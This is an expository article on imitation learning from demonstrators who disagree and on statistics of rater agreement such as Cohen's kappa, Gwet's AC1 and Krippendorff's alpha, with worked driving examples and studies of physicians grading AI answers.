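# Learning a policy from experts who disagree or are individually unreliable

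## What does it mean to learn from experts who disagree?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of others doing it. Engineers use it when demonstrating the right behaviour is easier than programming it, or when trial and error would be dangerous. An early use was teaching a car to steer from camera images. Most methods assume a single, nearly perfect expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines "the expert" more loosely, as one or more proficient agents taken together. Large collections of recordings usually come from many people, who often act differently in the same situation. How a learner should handle these differences depends on why they occur.

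### The basic terms

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) plainly explains the standard vocabulary used below. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and surroundings. An *action* is what the driver does in that state. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it. A *demonstrator* is a person or program whose actions someone records for a learner to copy, and each recorded trajectory is a *demonstration*. A *labeller* judges or classifies an item, such as a medical scan, without acting in the task.

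A *reward* r(s, a) is a number that scores one action in one state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. In ordinary imitation learning, the recordings contain states and actions but no rewards.

Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane on a narrow street. A driver behind it can cross into the oncoming lane and pass, or wait until the van leaves. A simulator can use a fixed rule to decide. In *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026), vehicles approaching a double-parked vehicle first try to change lanes and, if they cannot, check whether the roadway is wide enough to get by. Human drivers share no such rule, so the learner has only recordings in which some drivers pass and others wait.

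*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning applied to those recordings. The engineer cuts the trajectories into state–action pairs and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. For a choice between a few distinct actions, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s), a penalty that grows as the policy gives the recorded action less probability. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, a common penalty is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded values. Suppose ten drivers reach the van in exactly the same state, six pass and four wait, and the engineer treats the recordings as if one driver had made them all (*pooled data*). The policy with the lowest penalty then passes with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, regardless of which action was right.

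*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then searches for a policy with a high return under that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must drive across a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might teach it to turn right at one particular junction. Inverse reinforcement learning might find that the demonstrators prefer roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is also useful on streets that no demonstrator visited. The inferred reward must give the expert's policy at least as high a return as any other policy. Many rewards meet that condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so every practical method adds a criterion for choosing among them. The condition also assumes that the expert acts optimally for one reward. If one driver passes the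 van and another waits in the same state, both can be optimal for the same reward only if the two actions are equally good.

### Five reasons why recorded actions differ

One recorded action can have many causes, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose the reward counts seconds lost, and a driver considers a collision as bad as losing c seconds. Passing takes 5 seconds and has a probability p of causing a collision, while waiting takes 60 seconds and carries no risk. The expected loss from passing is 5 + p × c seconds, so a driver who wants the smaller expected loss passes when this is below 60. The reference driver has c = 200,000 and correctly estimates p as 1 in 10,000. This driver's expected loss from passing is 25 seconds, so the driver passes. Each driver in the table differs from the reference driver in one respect.

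| Reason for the difference | Collision cost c (seconds) | Chance p, as the driver sees it | Expected cost of passing | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 | Waits, having stalled while trying to pass |
| Lower skill | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 (a misjudgement) | 105 | Waits |
| Different information | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 (correct: from a high cab the driver sees a cyclist coming) | 105 | Waits |
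| Different values | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 105 | Waits |
| Equally good actions | 550,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 | Either |

A slip is an action that the driver did not intend and would not defend. Santana mentions demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily because their controls are coarse. Slips vary from one occasion to the next, so they are the easiest kind of difference to cancel out. Not all erratic movement is a slip, though. In the robot-teaching experiment in *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), some of the irregularity in novices' demonstrations came from exploring, and the rest came from errors at the controls.

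Lower skill produces errors that repeat. A driver who misjudges gaps today will misjudge them tomorrow, and may err in either direction, waiting needlessly or pulling out in front of a lorry. Because skill also depends on the situation, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator an *expertise level* that can change from state to state. This number measures how closely the demonstrator follows the best policy. Their example is a household in which one person is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

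Differences in information are harder to notice, because the missing information is not in the data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that much of the field implicitly assumes the learner and expert see the same state. In driving, this assumption can fail. A driver may react to the tail light of the car in front, which is invisible in overhead drone footage (*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, 2022), or to a horn, which a camera does not pick up (*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, 2022). In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate what only the expert sees, u, from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees, ε. In their model, the recorded action is π_E(s, u) + ε, where π_E is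 the expert's policy. An example of ε is a gust of wind, which can push the car sideways and alter the recorded steering at the same time. The disturbance is then correlated with the state, so collecting more data does not average it out.

A driver can have different values from the reference driver without making a mistake. The cautious driver in the table sees what the reference driver sees and judges it equally well, but considers a collision five times as bad.

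The three drivers in the middle of the table all face an expected cost of 105, and all wait. Someone watching a recording of this one encounter could not tell them apart. More recordings would distinguish the driver in the high cab, who will pass on days when no cyclist is coming. The misjudging driver and the cautious driver, however, wait every time. Their choice depends only on the product p × c, so no number of recordings of this state could separate an error about p from a preference about c. Statisticians would say the reason is not *identifiable*, meaning that another explanation fits unlimited data just as well. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) starts from a related difficulty, that different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, and concludes that a robot should estimate a person's skill and preferences together.

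Exact ties like the one in the last row are rare in choices between passing and waiting but common in the details of how people do things. One driver stops five metres behind the van and another stops eight metres behind it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that can be picked up by the handle or the rim. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) attributes such variety to personal style, equally good choices and factors missing from the observation. Two actions that look interchangeable in the data may therefore each have been right in different circumstances, for a reason the observation didn't record.

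Writers on labelling often use a coarser division. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when labellers have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Slips clearly count as noise, and differences in values as signal. The driver in the high cab fits neither category very well, because the driver made no error and has no unusual view of what matters.

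### Six policies the learner could aim for

The *target policy* is the policy the learner is meant to end up with. It need not be any demonstrator's policy. An engineer who picks a training method without naming a target has still picked one, because the method will lead the learner to some policy.

One option is to copy the single demonstrator with the highest measured return. This assumes that all the demonstrators share a measurable reward. It suits differences in skill, provided that the same person is best in nearly every situation. Otherwise the learner misses what the others do better. The learner also copies the best demonstrator's mistakes. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) constructs a case in which two demonstrators earn the same mediocre return, but switching between them at the right moments is optimal.

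The average of the experts' actions can mean two things. One is the mean of the recorded numbers, which suits small errors in a continuous quantity. If ten drivers all pass the van, each aiming to leave a metre of room and missing by a little, the mean gap will be close to a metre. This assumes that errors scatter evenly around the right value and that anything between two good actions is also good. The second assumption fails when some drivers pass and others wait. Suppose half the drivers steer 2.5 metres to the side at 20 kilometres an hour and half stop. The mean is 1.25 metres to the side at 10 kilometres an hour, which takes the car into the corner of the van. The other kind of average is a mixture, a policy that imitates each demonstrator with a fixed probability. A mixture picks one whole action, so it avoids that crash, but it reproduces each demonstrator's faults in proportion to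 that probability. As Cheng and colleagues note, one bad demonstrator can be enough to make the mixture bad.

Choosing the majority action in each state removes slips and scattered errors of skill. It works if the largest group is usually right, people don't make the same mistakes, and enough of them have been in the same state for the count to be informative. If novices outnumber experts, it selects what novices usually do. If people want different things, the larger group's preference prevails in every state, however much the choice matters to the rest. When several actions are equally good, choosing the most common one does no harm in a single state, but doing so separately in each state can combine the start of one plan with the end of another.

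Cheng and colleagues define a target that copies the best demonstrator in each state. The best is the one with the highest V^k(s), the expected return if demonstrator k takes over in state s and continues to the end. This target suits demonstrators whose skill varies with the situation, as when one driver handles the van best and another handles the roundabout after it. It again needs a common reward, as well as an estimate of V^k(s) even in states that demonstrator k never entered, which recordings alone rarely supply. Cheng and colleagues get their estimates by letting the demonstrators take over partway through an episode and observing the rewards. In a state where every demonstrator does badly, copying the best of them still gives a bad action.

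Using an unobserved optimal policy as the target removes that limit, because nobody has to have demonstrated the whole policy. This assumes that one best policy exists and that each demonstrator departs from it to some degree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, define a demonstrator's expertise level as the probability that any given state–action pair in the demonstrator's recordings came from the optimal policy. For Beliaev and colleagues, an expertise level of 1 means acting exactly as the optimal policy does, and 0 means choosing at random. The optimal policy plays the same role for actions as the *latent truth* does in labelling research, where it is a correct answer that nobody observes and that researchers infer from fallible labellers. This approach suits disagreements caused by slips or lower skill, and it can accommodate ties, because an optimal policy may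 give probability to several actions. It handles the other two reasons for disagreement badly. If most drivers pass, the cautious driver and the driver in the high cab would both be rated as unskilled. For hidden information, Shao and colleagues instead use a target the learner can reach, namely the action that the better-informed expert would take on average, given everything the learner has seen so far in the episode.

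The remaining candidate is a fair compromise between values. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) suppose that people face the same states and actions but have different rewards, so each has their own optimal policy. They use ideas from voting theory to choose one policy for the group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of such work, adds that the policy itself must be fair, because a reward model that combines people's judgements acceptably can still lead to an unfair policy. A compromise suits experts with different values, but it assumes that what people do expresses what they want. A mistake, such as misjudging a gap, then counts as a preference and influences the chosen policy.

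A designer has to choose between these last two targets before choosing an algorithm. Aiming for an unobserved optimal policy requires estimating how far each driver falls short of it, while aiming for a compromise requires deciding how much weight each driver's wishes deserve. The recordings can't show which target is right, because those of the misjudging driver and the cautious driver are identical. The designer has to ask the drivers, watch them in other situations, or decide whose values the car should serve.

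### Why demonstrations are harder than labels

Five radiologists can grade the same scan, and their grades don't affect which scan comes next. Beliaev and colleagues name three ways in which demonstrations are harder to work with than labels like these: demonstrators may not visit the same states, each state depends on what happened before it, and the best policy may spread its probability over several actions, whereas a label has one right answer.

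Drivers who behave differently encounter different states. One who keeps well back sees the van from thirty metres, one who follows closely sees it from five, and a third who turned off a street earlier never meets it. Many states in a real data set therefore have a record from only one person, and comparing two drivers requires first deciding which of their states are similar enough. Pooling the data also gives more weight to decisions that take longer to carry out. Equipment that stores ten state–action pairs a second keeps 600 from a one-minute wait and 50 from a five-second pass, so the driver who waits has twelve times the weight of the driver who passes, although each made one decision.

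The dependence between states shows up in the formula for the return. Cheng and colleagues write the expected return over T steps as

V^π = T × E_{s∼d^π} E_{a∼π(·|s)} [ r(s, a) ],

where E stands for an average and d^π is the distribution of states that the policy π itself leads to. The policy enters twice, through the actions and through the states in which it has to choose them. For a program that labels scans, the corresponding formula has a fixed distribution of scans in place of d^π, so one wrong label costs one wrong label. A car that pulls out slightly too little ends up beside the van with too little room. If no competent driver was ever in that position, the recordings contain no example of how to get out of it, the next action is likely to be worse, and the car moves further from anything in the data. Gammelli and colleagues and Santana both describe this build-up of errors under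 the name *covariate shift*. A demonstrator's slip can even be useful here, if the recording goes on to show the recovery.

Whether an action is good also depends on what follows it. A driver can sensibly pull out and pass the van, or stay behind it. A learner that copies a good driver who is passing for one second, then a good driver who is waiting for the next, can end up stopped in the oncoming lane, where neither driver would have stopped.

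## How is disagreement between experts measured?

Two drivers seldom reach exactly the same state, so recordings of driving offer few chances to count how often people agree. Researchers usually avoid this problem by showing everyone the same items and asking for a judgement on each. Suppose two driving instructors watch 100 video clips of a car stopped behind a delivery van and judge whether it is safe to pass in each. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of clips on which they give the same answer.

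Percent agreement makes no allowance for luck. If both instructors ignored the clips and said yes at random nine times out of ten, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Measures of *chance-corrected agreement* therefore compare the observed agreement, A_o, with the agreement expected from luck, A_e. Most of them have the form

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than luck, and negative for anything worse. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes A_e directly. It follows from an assumption about how people would label if nothing but luck made them agree, and different measures make different assumptions.

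| Measure | Formula | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A_o = matching items ÷ all items | Two labellers, or the average over all pairs of labellers |
| Cohen's kappa | (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e), with A_e = Σ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ | Two labellers who both judge every item, unordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same, with A_e = Σ pₖ² | Several labels per item, the same number for each, unordered categories |
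| Gwet's AC1 | The same, with A_e = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1) | Two or more labellers, unordered categories, one of which dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D_o / D_e | Any number of labellers, missing labels, and categories, ranks or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | V_item / (V_item + V_labeller + V_rest) | Numerical scores from several labellers |

In these formulas, pₖ is the share of all labels that fall in category k, p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the corresponding shares of the first and second labeller's labels, and q is the number of categories. For Fleiss' kappa and AC1 with several labellers, A_o is the share of each item's label pairs that agree, averaged over items.

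Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement, as 1 − D_o/D_e. D_o is the average distance between two labels of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated 200 questions as easy (0), medium (1) or hard (2). The distance was the squared difference, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha was only 0.208. AC2 similarly extends AC1 to ordered categories by giving partial credit for near misses. With the weights in *PrivDev* (2026), two labellers one point apart on a five-point scale get 94% of the credit for a match.

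The *intraclass correlation* splits the variance of the scores into a part due to real differences between items (V_item), a part due to some labellers scoring higher than others overall (V_labeller), and everything else (V_rest). The version in the table describes one labeller's scores. For the average of k labellers, V_labeller and V_rest are each divided by k, which raises the correlation. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five senior experts scoring treatment reports, equivalent to about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single expert.

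The intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the items are. In the same study, the correlation was lowest for instructions on taking the medicine. It was 0.645 for reports by AI models and 0.643 for reports by doctors, but 0.748 for the two sets together, even though combining the sets changed none of the experts' scores. Several models had scored more than a point above the doctors on these instructions, so combining the sets probably increased V_item.

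### The prevalence paradox

Suppose the van leaves plenty of room in nearly all of 100 clips. Both instructors say yes to 90 and disagree on the other ten, with each saying no to five. In another set of 100 clips, half the gaps are tight. The instructors again disagree on ten, but now both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45.

| | Mostly safe clips | Evenly mixed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
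| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 0 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the mostly safe set, each instructor says yes 95% of the time, so kappa's expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement is slightly lower, at 0.90, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. In the mixed set, kappa's expected agreement is only 0.50. AC1's expected agreement for the mostly safe set is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. As one label's share approaches 100%, AC1's expected agreement falls towards 0, while kappa's rises towards 1. *Whose Safety?* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) with describing the paradox of a low kappa when labellers rarely disagree.

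Kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, can be low even when raters usually agree, a problem that recurred in studies published in 2025 and 2026. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label, so two raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 models but had a kappa of 0.00. Two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their kappa was −0.11. Similar raw agreement gives a much higher kappa when the labels are more balanced. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), two AI models tagged 4,967 health queries and agreed 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

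The paradox can also reverse a ranking. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students judged 2,800 answers to patients' questions. Pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used the patient's records, and 58.1% of the time on whether it answered the question. Yet Fleiss' kappa was lower for the first judgment (0.222) than for the second (0.347). For the use of records, 82.6% of labels were "yes", which raises the agreement expected by chance to 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the other judgment. AC1, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.72 for the first judgment and 0.38 for the second.

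A milder form of this effect appears in the German study, where the physicians also judged whether answers by five AI models were correct. For Gemma 3 4B, which was right on only 13.6% of the questions, they agreed 89.1% of the time and kappa was 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, whose answers were more evenly split between right and wrong, raw agreement was lower (82.9%) but kappa was higher (0.656).

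A low kappa can reflect real disagreement rather than the paradox. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) asked three physicians which of two simulated patients' replies was more realistic, with "comparable" as a third option. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06, which they attribute to the paradox, citing "substantial raw agreement". But their own figures show that pairs of physicians agreed on only 29% to 42% of the 41 dialogues, about what random choice among three options would give. AC1 was also low, at 0.06, so the physicians really did disagree. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, answered "comparable" in 22 dialogues, mostly about other kinds of illness. On the remaining 19, AC1 was 0.48.

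Kappa can be the right measure even where the paradox is real. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had two reviewers check 200 actions by AI agents. They agreed on whether the action was correct 95.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.173. One reviewer marked 197 actions correct and three uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and eight incorrect, so they never both called an action incorrect. They turned out to understand "correct" differently, and Pochampally stopped using the label as a validated measure. Raw agreement on whether the action matched the intended one was only slightly higher, at 97.0%, but kappa was 0.687, because the reviewers identified six of the same mismatches. If the instructors' job is to spot dangerous gaps, their kappa of −0.05 is useful because it reflects that they never spotted the same one, which an AC1 of 0.89 hides.

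*Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke (2023) for the related objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate. Another alternative, PABAK, fixes expected agreement at one half for yes/no labels, so it equals 2A_o − 1, or 0.80 for both sets of clips. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, PABAK depends only on observed agreement, so it adds no information to percent agreement. Some researchers with very uneven labels report AC1 beside kappa, according to the survey *Counting on Consensus* (2026). The four counts in the table provide more information than either coefficient.

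### What agreement implies about accuracy

An engineer who plans to train a model on expert labels mainly wants to know how often the experts are right. For a yes/no question with a correct answer, agreement gives a clue. Suppose two labellers are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability p², or both wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

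A_o = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 ± √(2A_o − 1)) / 2.

If two labellers choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability p, their agreement rate can be used to estimate p. When they agree 80% of the time, p is about 0.89 or 0.11. The agreement rate alone can't rule out 0.11, at which both are usually wrong, so choosing 0.89 requires assuming that the labellers do better than guessing.

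Each of these labellers is right on 89% of items, so even a perfect model would match one only 89% of the time. Two labellers match each other 80% of the time, because either can be wrong. A model that also matches a labeller 80% of the time is about as accurate as the labellers, and one that matches 85% of the time is right on about 95% of items, provided its errors are independent of theirs.

Two experts can agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't establish accuracy. With two possible labels, let e be each expert's error rate and c the probability that both are wrong on the same item. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so their observed agreement is A_o = 1 − 2(e − c). Agreement of 80% therefore shows only that e − c is 0.10. Suppose two driving instructors judge whether a gap is safe in 100 video clips. In 20 clips, a parked lorry hides an oncoming cyclist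 from the camera, and both instructors wrongly call the gap safe. Each also makes ten other mistakes, on different clips from the other instructor. They still agree on 80 clips, but each is right on only 70. A perfect model would match each instructor on 70 clips, so it would look worse than the other instructor, who matches on 80. A model that missed the same cyclists could score higher than the perfect one. Without an assumption about c, 80% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 10% to 90%.

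The German study allows a rough check on whether experts make errors independently. Its ten physicians agreed in pairs 84.1% of the time on whether an answer was correct. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 91% of the time. A majority of nine such physicians would almost never be wrong, so the tenth should match it about 91% of the time. Philipp and colleagues measured 88.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.7% to 89.8%, so the physicians' errors probably overlapped. Some questions may have been hard for everyone. All ten also saw the same reference answer while judging, so a flaw in it could have misled several of them.

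High agreement can also come from a shared standard that others would reject. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI models and human experts judged the significance of points made in reviews of scientific papers. Agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.83 to 0.88 between pairs of AI models, 0.44 between human experts, and 0.43 to 0.55 between a model and a human. The models' higher agreement with one another could come from similar biases, so it doesn't show that they are better judges than the experts. Statistical methods that infer each labeller's accuracy from overlapping labels also have to make assumptions about shared errors.

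### Words for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary, but *Whose Safety?* still used them in November 2026.

The bands don't correspond to fixed levels of accuracy. Suppose two labellers make independent errors and are each right 95% of the time on both yes and no items. Their kappa is 0.81 ("almost perfect") if half the items are truly yes, but 0.45 ("moderate") if only one in twenty is. The band also depends on the statistic. For the correctness of answers, the physicians in the German study had an average kappa of 0.612 and an average alpha of 0.598, which fall in different bands although the ratings are the same. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) applies the band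 names to AC1, describing values from 0.782 to 0.947 as "substantial to near-perfect". Doing the same for the mostly safe clips would move the instructors from the bottom band ("poor", for values below zero) to the top one on the same answers.

### What a human benchmark of 77% means

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals as well as people can. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with one partner. In the resulting test, a model has to identify which proposal a particular researcher preferred in each of 92 pairs. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers.

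The 77% is a rate of agreement between researchers, though Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of researchers' accuracy. The preference that counts as correct comes from one researcher, who was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different prompts, and often no other researcher had scored both. For these pairs, the calculation draws a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and treats the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The preference being tested may therefore combine scores from two people, each of whom scored one proposal.

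The calculation excludes the seven ties, leaving 85 pairs. A model has to choose in every pair, and counting the ties as coin flips would lower the human figure to about 75%. The more usual method, which compares the preferences of researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. Baig and colleagues removed some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times, and when they made most of those removals at random, the human figure ranged from 70% to 82%.

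The 77% applies to clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and each of these two figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons.

If each pair has a better proposal and the researchers' errors are independent, a perfect judge would score at least 77% and probably more. This is because the preferences that count as correct must be right at least 77% of the time. They would be right exactly 77% of the time only if the other researchers never made a mistake. If the preferences and the other researchers are equally accurate, the figure is 87%. Fable 5 scored 60%, well below 77%.

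### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Numerical scores allow a finer breakdown of disagreement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, and distinguish three kinds. Suppose the driving instructors now score the safety of each gap out of ten. If one averages 7 and the other 5 on the same clips, the difference is *level noise*. If one is consistently stricter about cyclists and the other about lorries, that is *pattern noise*. If an instructor gives a clip 7 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, that is *occasion noise*. When the three vary independently, their variances add up:

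total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Level noise corresponds to V_labeller in the intraclass correlation. Pattern noise and occasion noise are both part of V_rest, and researchers can separate them only by having the same person judge the same item more than once, ideally after that person has forgotten their first answer.

Each kind of noise needs a different remedy. Subtracting each instructor's average score removes level noise, as long as the instructors have judged comparable clips. Averaging an instructor's repeated scores reduces occasion noise but not pattern noise, which shrinks only when more people judge each item. In *TASTE*, level noise could reverse a preference, because a harsh scorer might give the better proposal a 3 while a generous scorer gives the worse one a 4. Baig and colleagues think that such differences in how people use the scale make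 their 77% a slight underestimate.

None of the three includes *bias*, the average error that everyone shares. If every instructor scores every gap two points too high, the differences between their scores stay the same, and so does every measure of agreement.

### Why agreement statistics cannot separate errors from values

The three kinds of noise do not separate mistakes from preferences either. The misjudging driver and the cautious driver, who both wait behind the van every time, would both show up as level noise. Every statistic in this section has this problem, because each is calculated from a table that records who gave which label to which item but not why. A kappa of 0.4, for example, can result from mistakes by people who want the same thing or from differences in what people want.

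Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of their disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 11%, the proposal's text was confusing or it was unclear how far it answered the prompt. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they disagreed about how important, feasible or novel the proposal was, or how much each of these should count. The remaining 19% had other causes. Careful reading would have prevented the misreadings, and an experiment could in principle settle whether a technique works, but neither would settle how much novelty should count against feasibility.

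## How much do doctors disagree, and about what?

Doctors are convenient subjects for research on disagreement because many of them can judge the same slide, chart or conversation. How much they disagree varies with the task. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists kappas from earlier studies: 0.085 for identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports, 0.28 for diagnosing major depression, and 0.38 for recognising a pattern called periodic discharges in recordings of brain activity. Kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how often doctors agree, so these figures don't show which task is hardest. They also don't show why doctors disagree, but larger studies offer some evidence on that. In most of those studies doctors label cases, while in studies of sepsis they choose drug doses,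 the closest medical equivalent of a demonstration.

### Grading AI models' answers

HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions. For part of it, physicians read a conversation and a model's answer, then marked whether the answer met one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. The physicians chose "met" 77.0% of the time and split on 22.5% of the combinations. Two judgements drawn at random from the whole set would differ 35% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.37.

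Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the labels into three parts.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some choose "met" more often) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion, or rubric (some are easier to meet) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They equate the first part with level noise and the last with pattern noise plus occasion noise. But the last part, "everything else", also includes real differences between answers, because their calculation has no separate term for the case. If one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the labels vary even when every physician agrees. The rate of split cases gives a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is noise. When pairs of physicians split on a share D of cases, the variance within cases is D/2, or about 0.11 here. Subtracting the physicians' variance of 0.0043 leaves noise of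 about 60% of the total variance. The other 22 points of the 81.8% are differences between cases on which physicians agree.

The 2.4% means that physicians are about equally lenient. Their underlying rates of choosing "met" have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But equal leniency doesn't imply equal skill, because a physician who chose "met" at random 77% of the time would look typical on this measure.

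Most other explanations that Borgohain and Mariathas tried also failed. The criterion helps predict whether an answer passes, but it accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties was significant. A model given a numerical summary of each case's full text predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

Missing information did affect how much doctors disagreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on tags for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

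| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the number of split cases divided by the number of agreed ones. If a parent asks about a dose for a child without giving the child's weight, one physician may think the answer should have asked for it, while another accepts a general range. A second set of tags shows the same pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

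These are associations, because nobody supplied the missing details and had the answers graded again. The odds ratio compares raw rates, so it doesn't adjust for other relevant ways in which conversations with missing context may differ from the rest. The tags account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

The odds ratio of 1.01 for medical ambiguity comes from physicians who were grading answers, not treating patients. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer was right to call the evidence unclear. Ambiguity may therefore still divide doctors when they have to choose a treatment.

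Borgohain and Mariathas also report an inverted U, in which physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because they measure an answer's quality by its share of "met" labels, which come from the same judgements that define disagreement. If 95% of the labels are "met", at most 10% of the cases with two graders can be split. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality without the case in question, the share of variation in disagreement explained by quality fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

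The data are also limited because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. If one doctor in ten would choose "not met", two graders will split 18% of the time, and if half would, they will split 50% of the time. A single split can't show whether one grader holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data also can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

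### Eleven consultants and sixty patient records

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how doctors disagree about how ill a patient is, and how this affects models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 hourly records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable circulation). Each record had six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen supplied, the blood oxygen level, the blood pressure and the heart rate.

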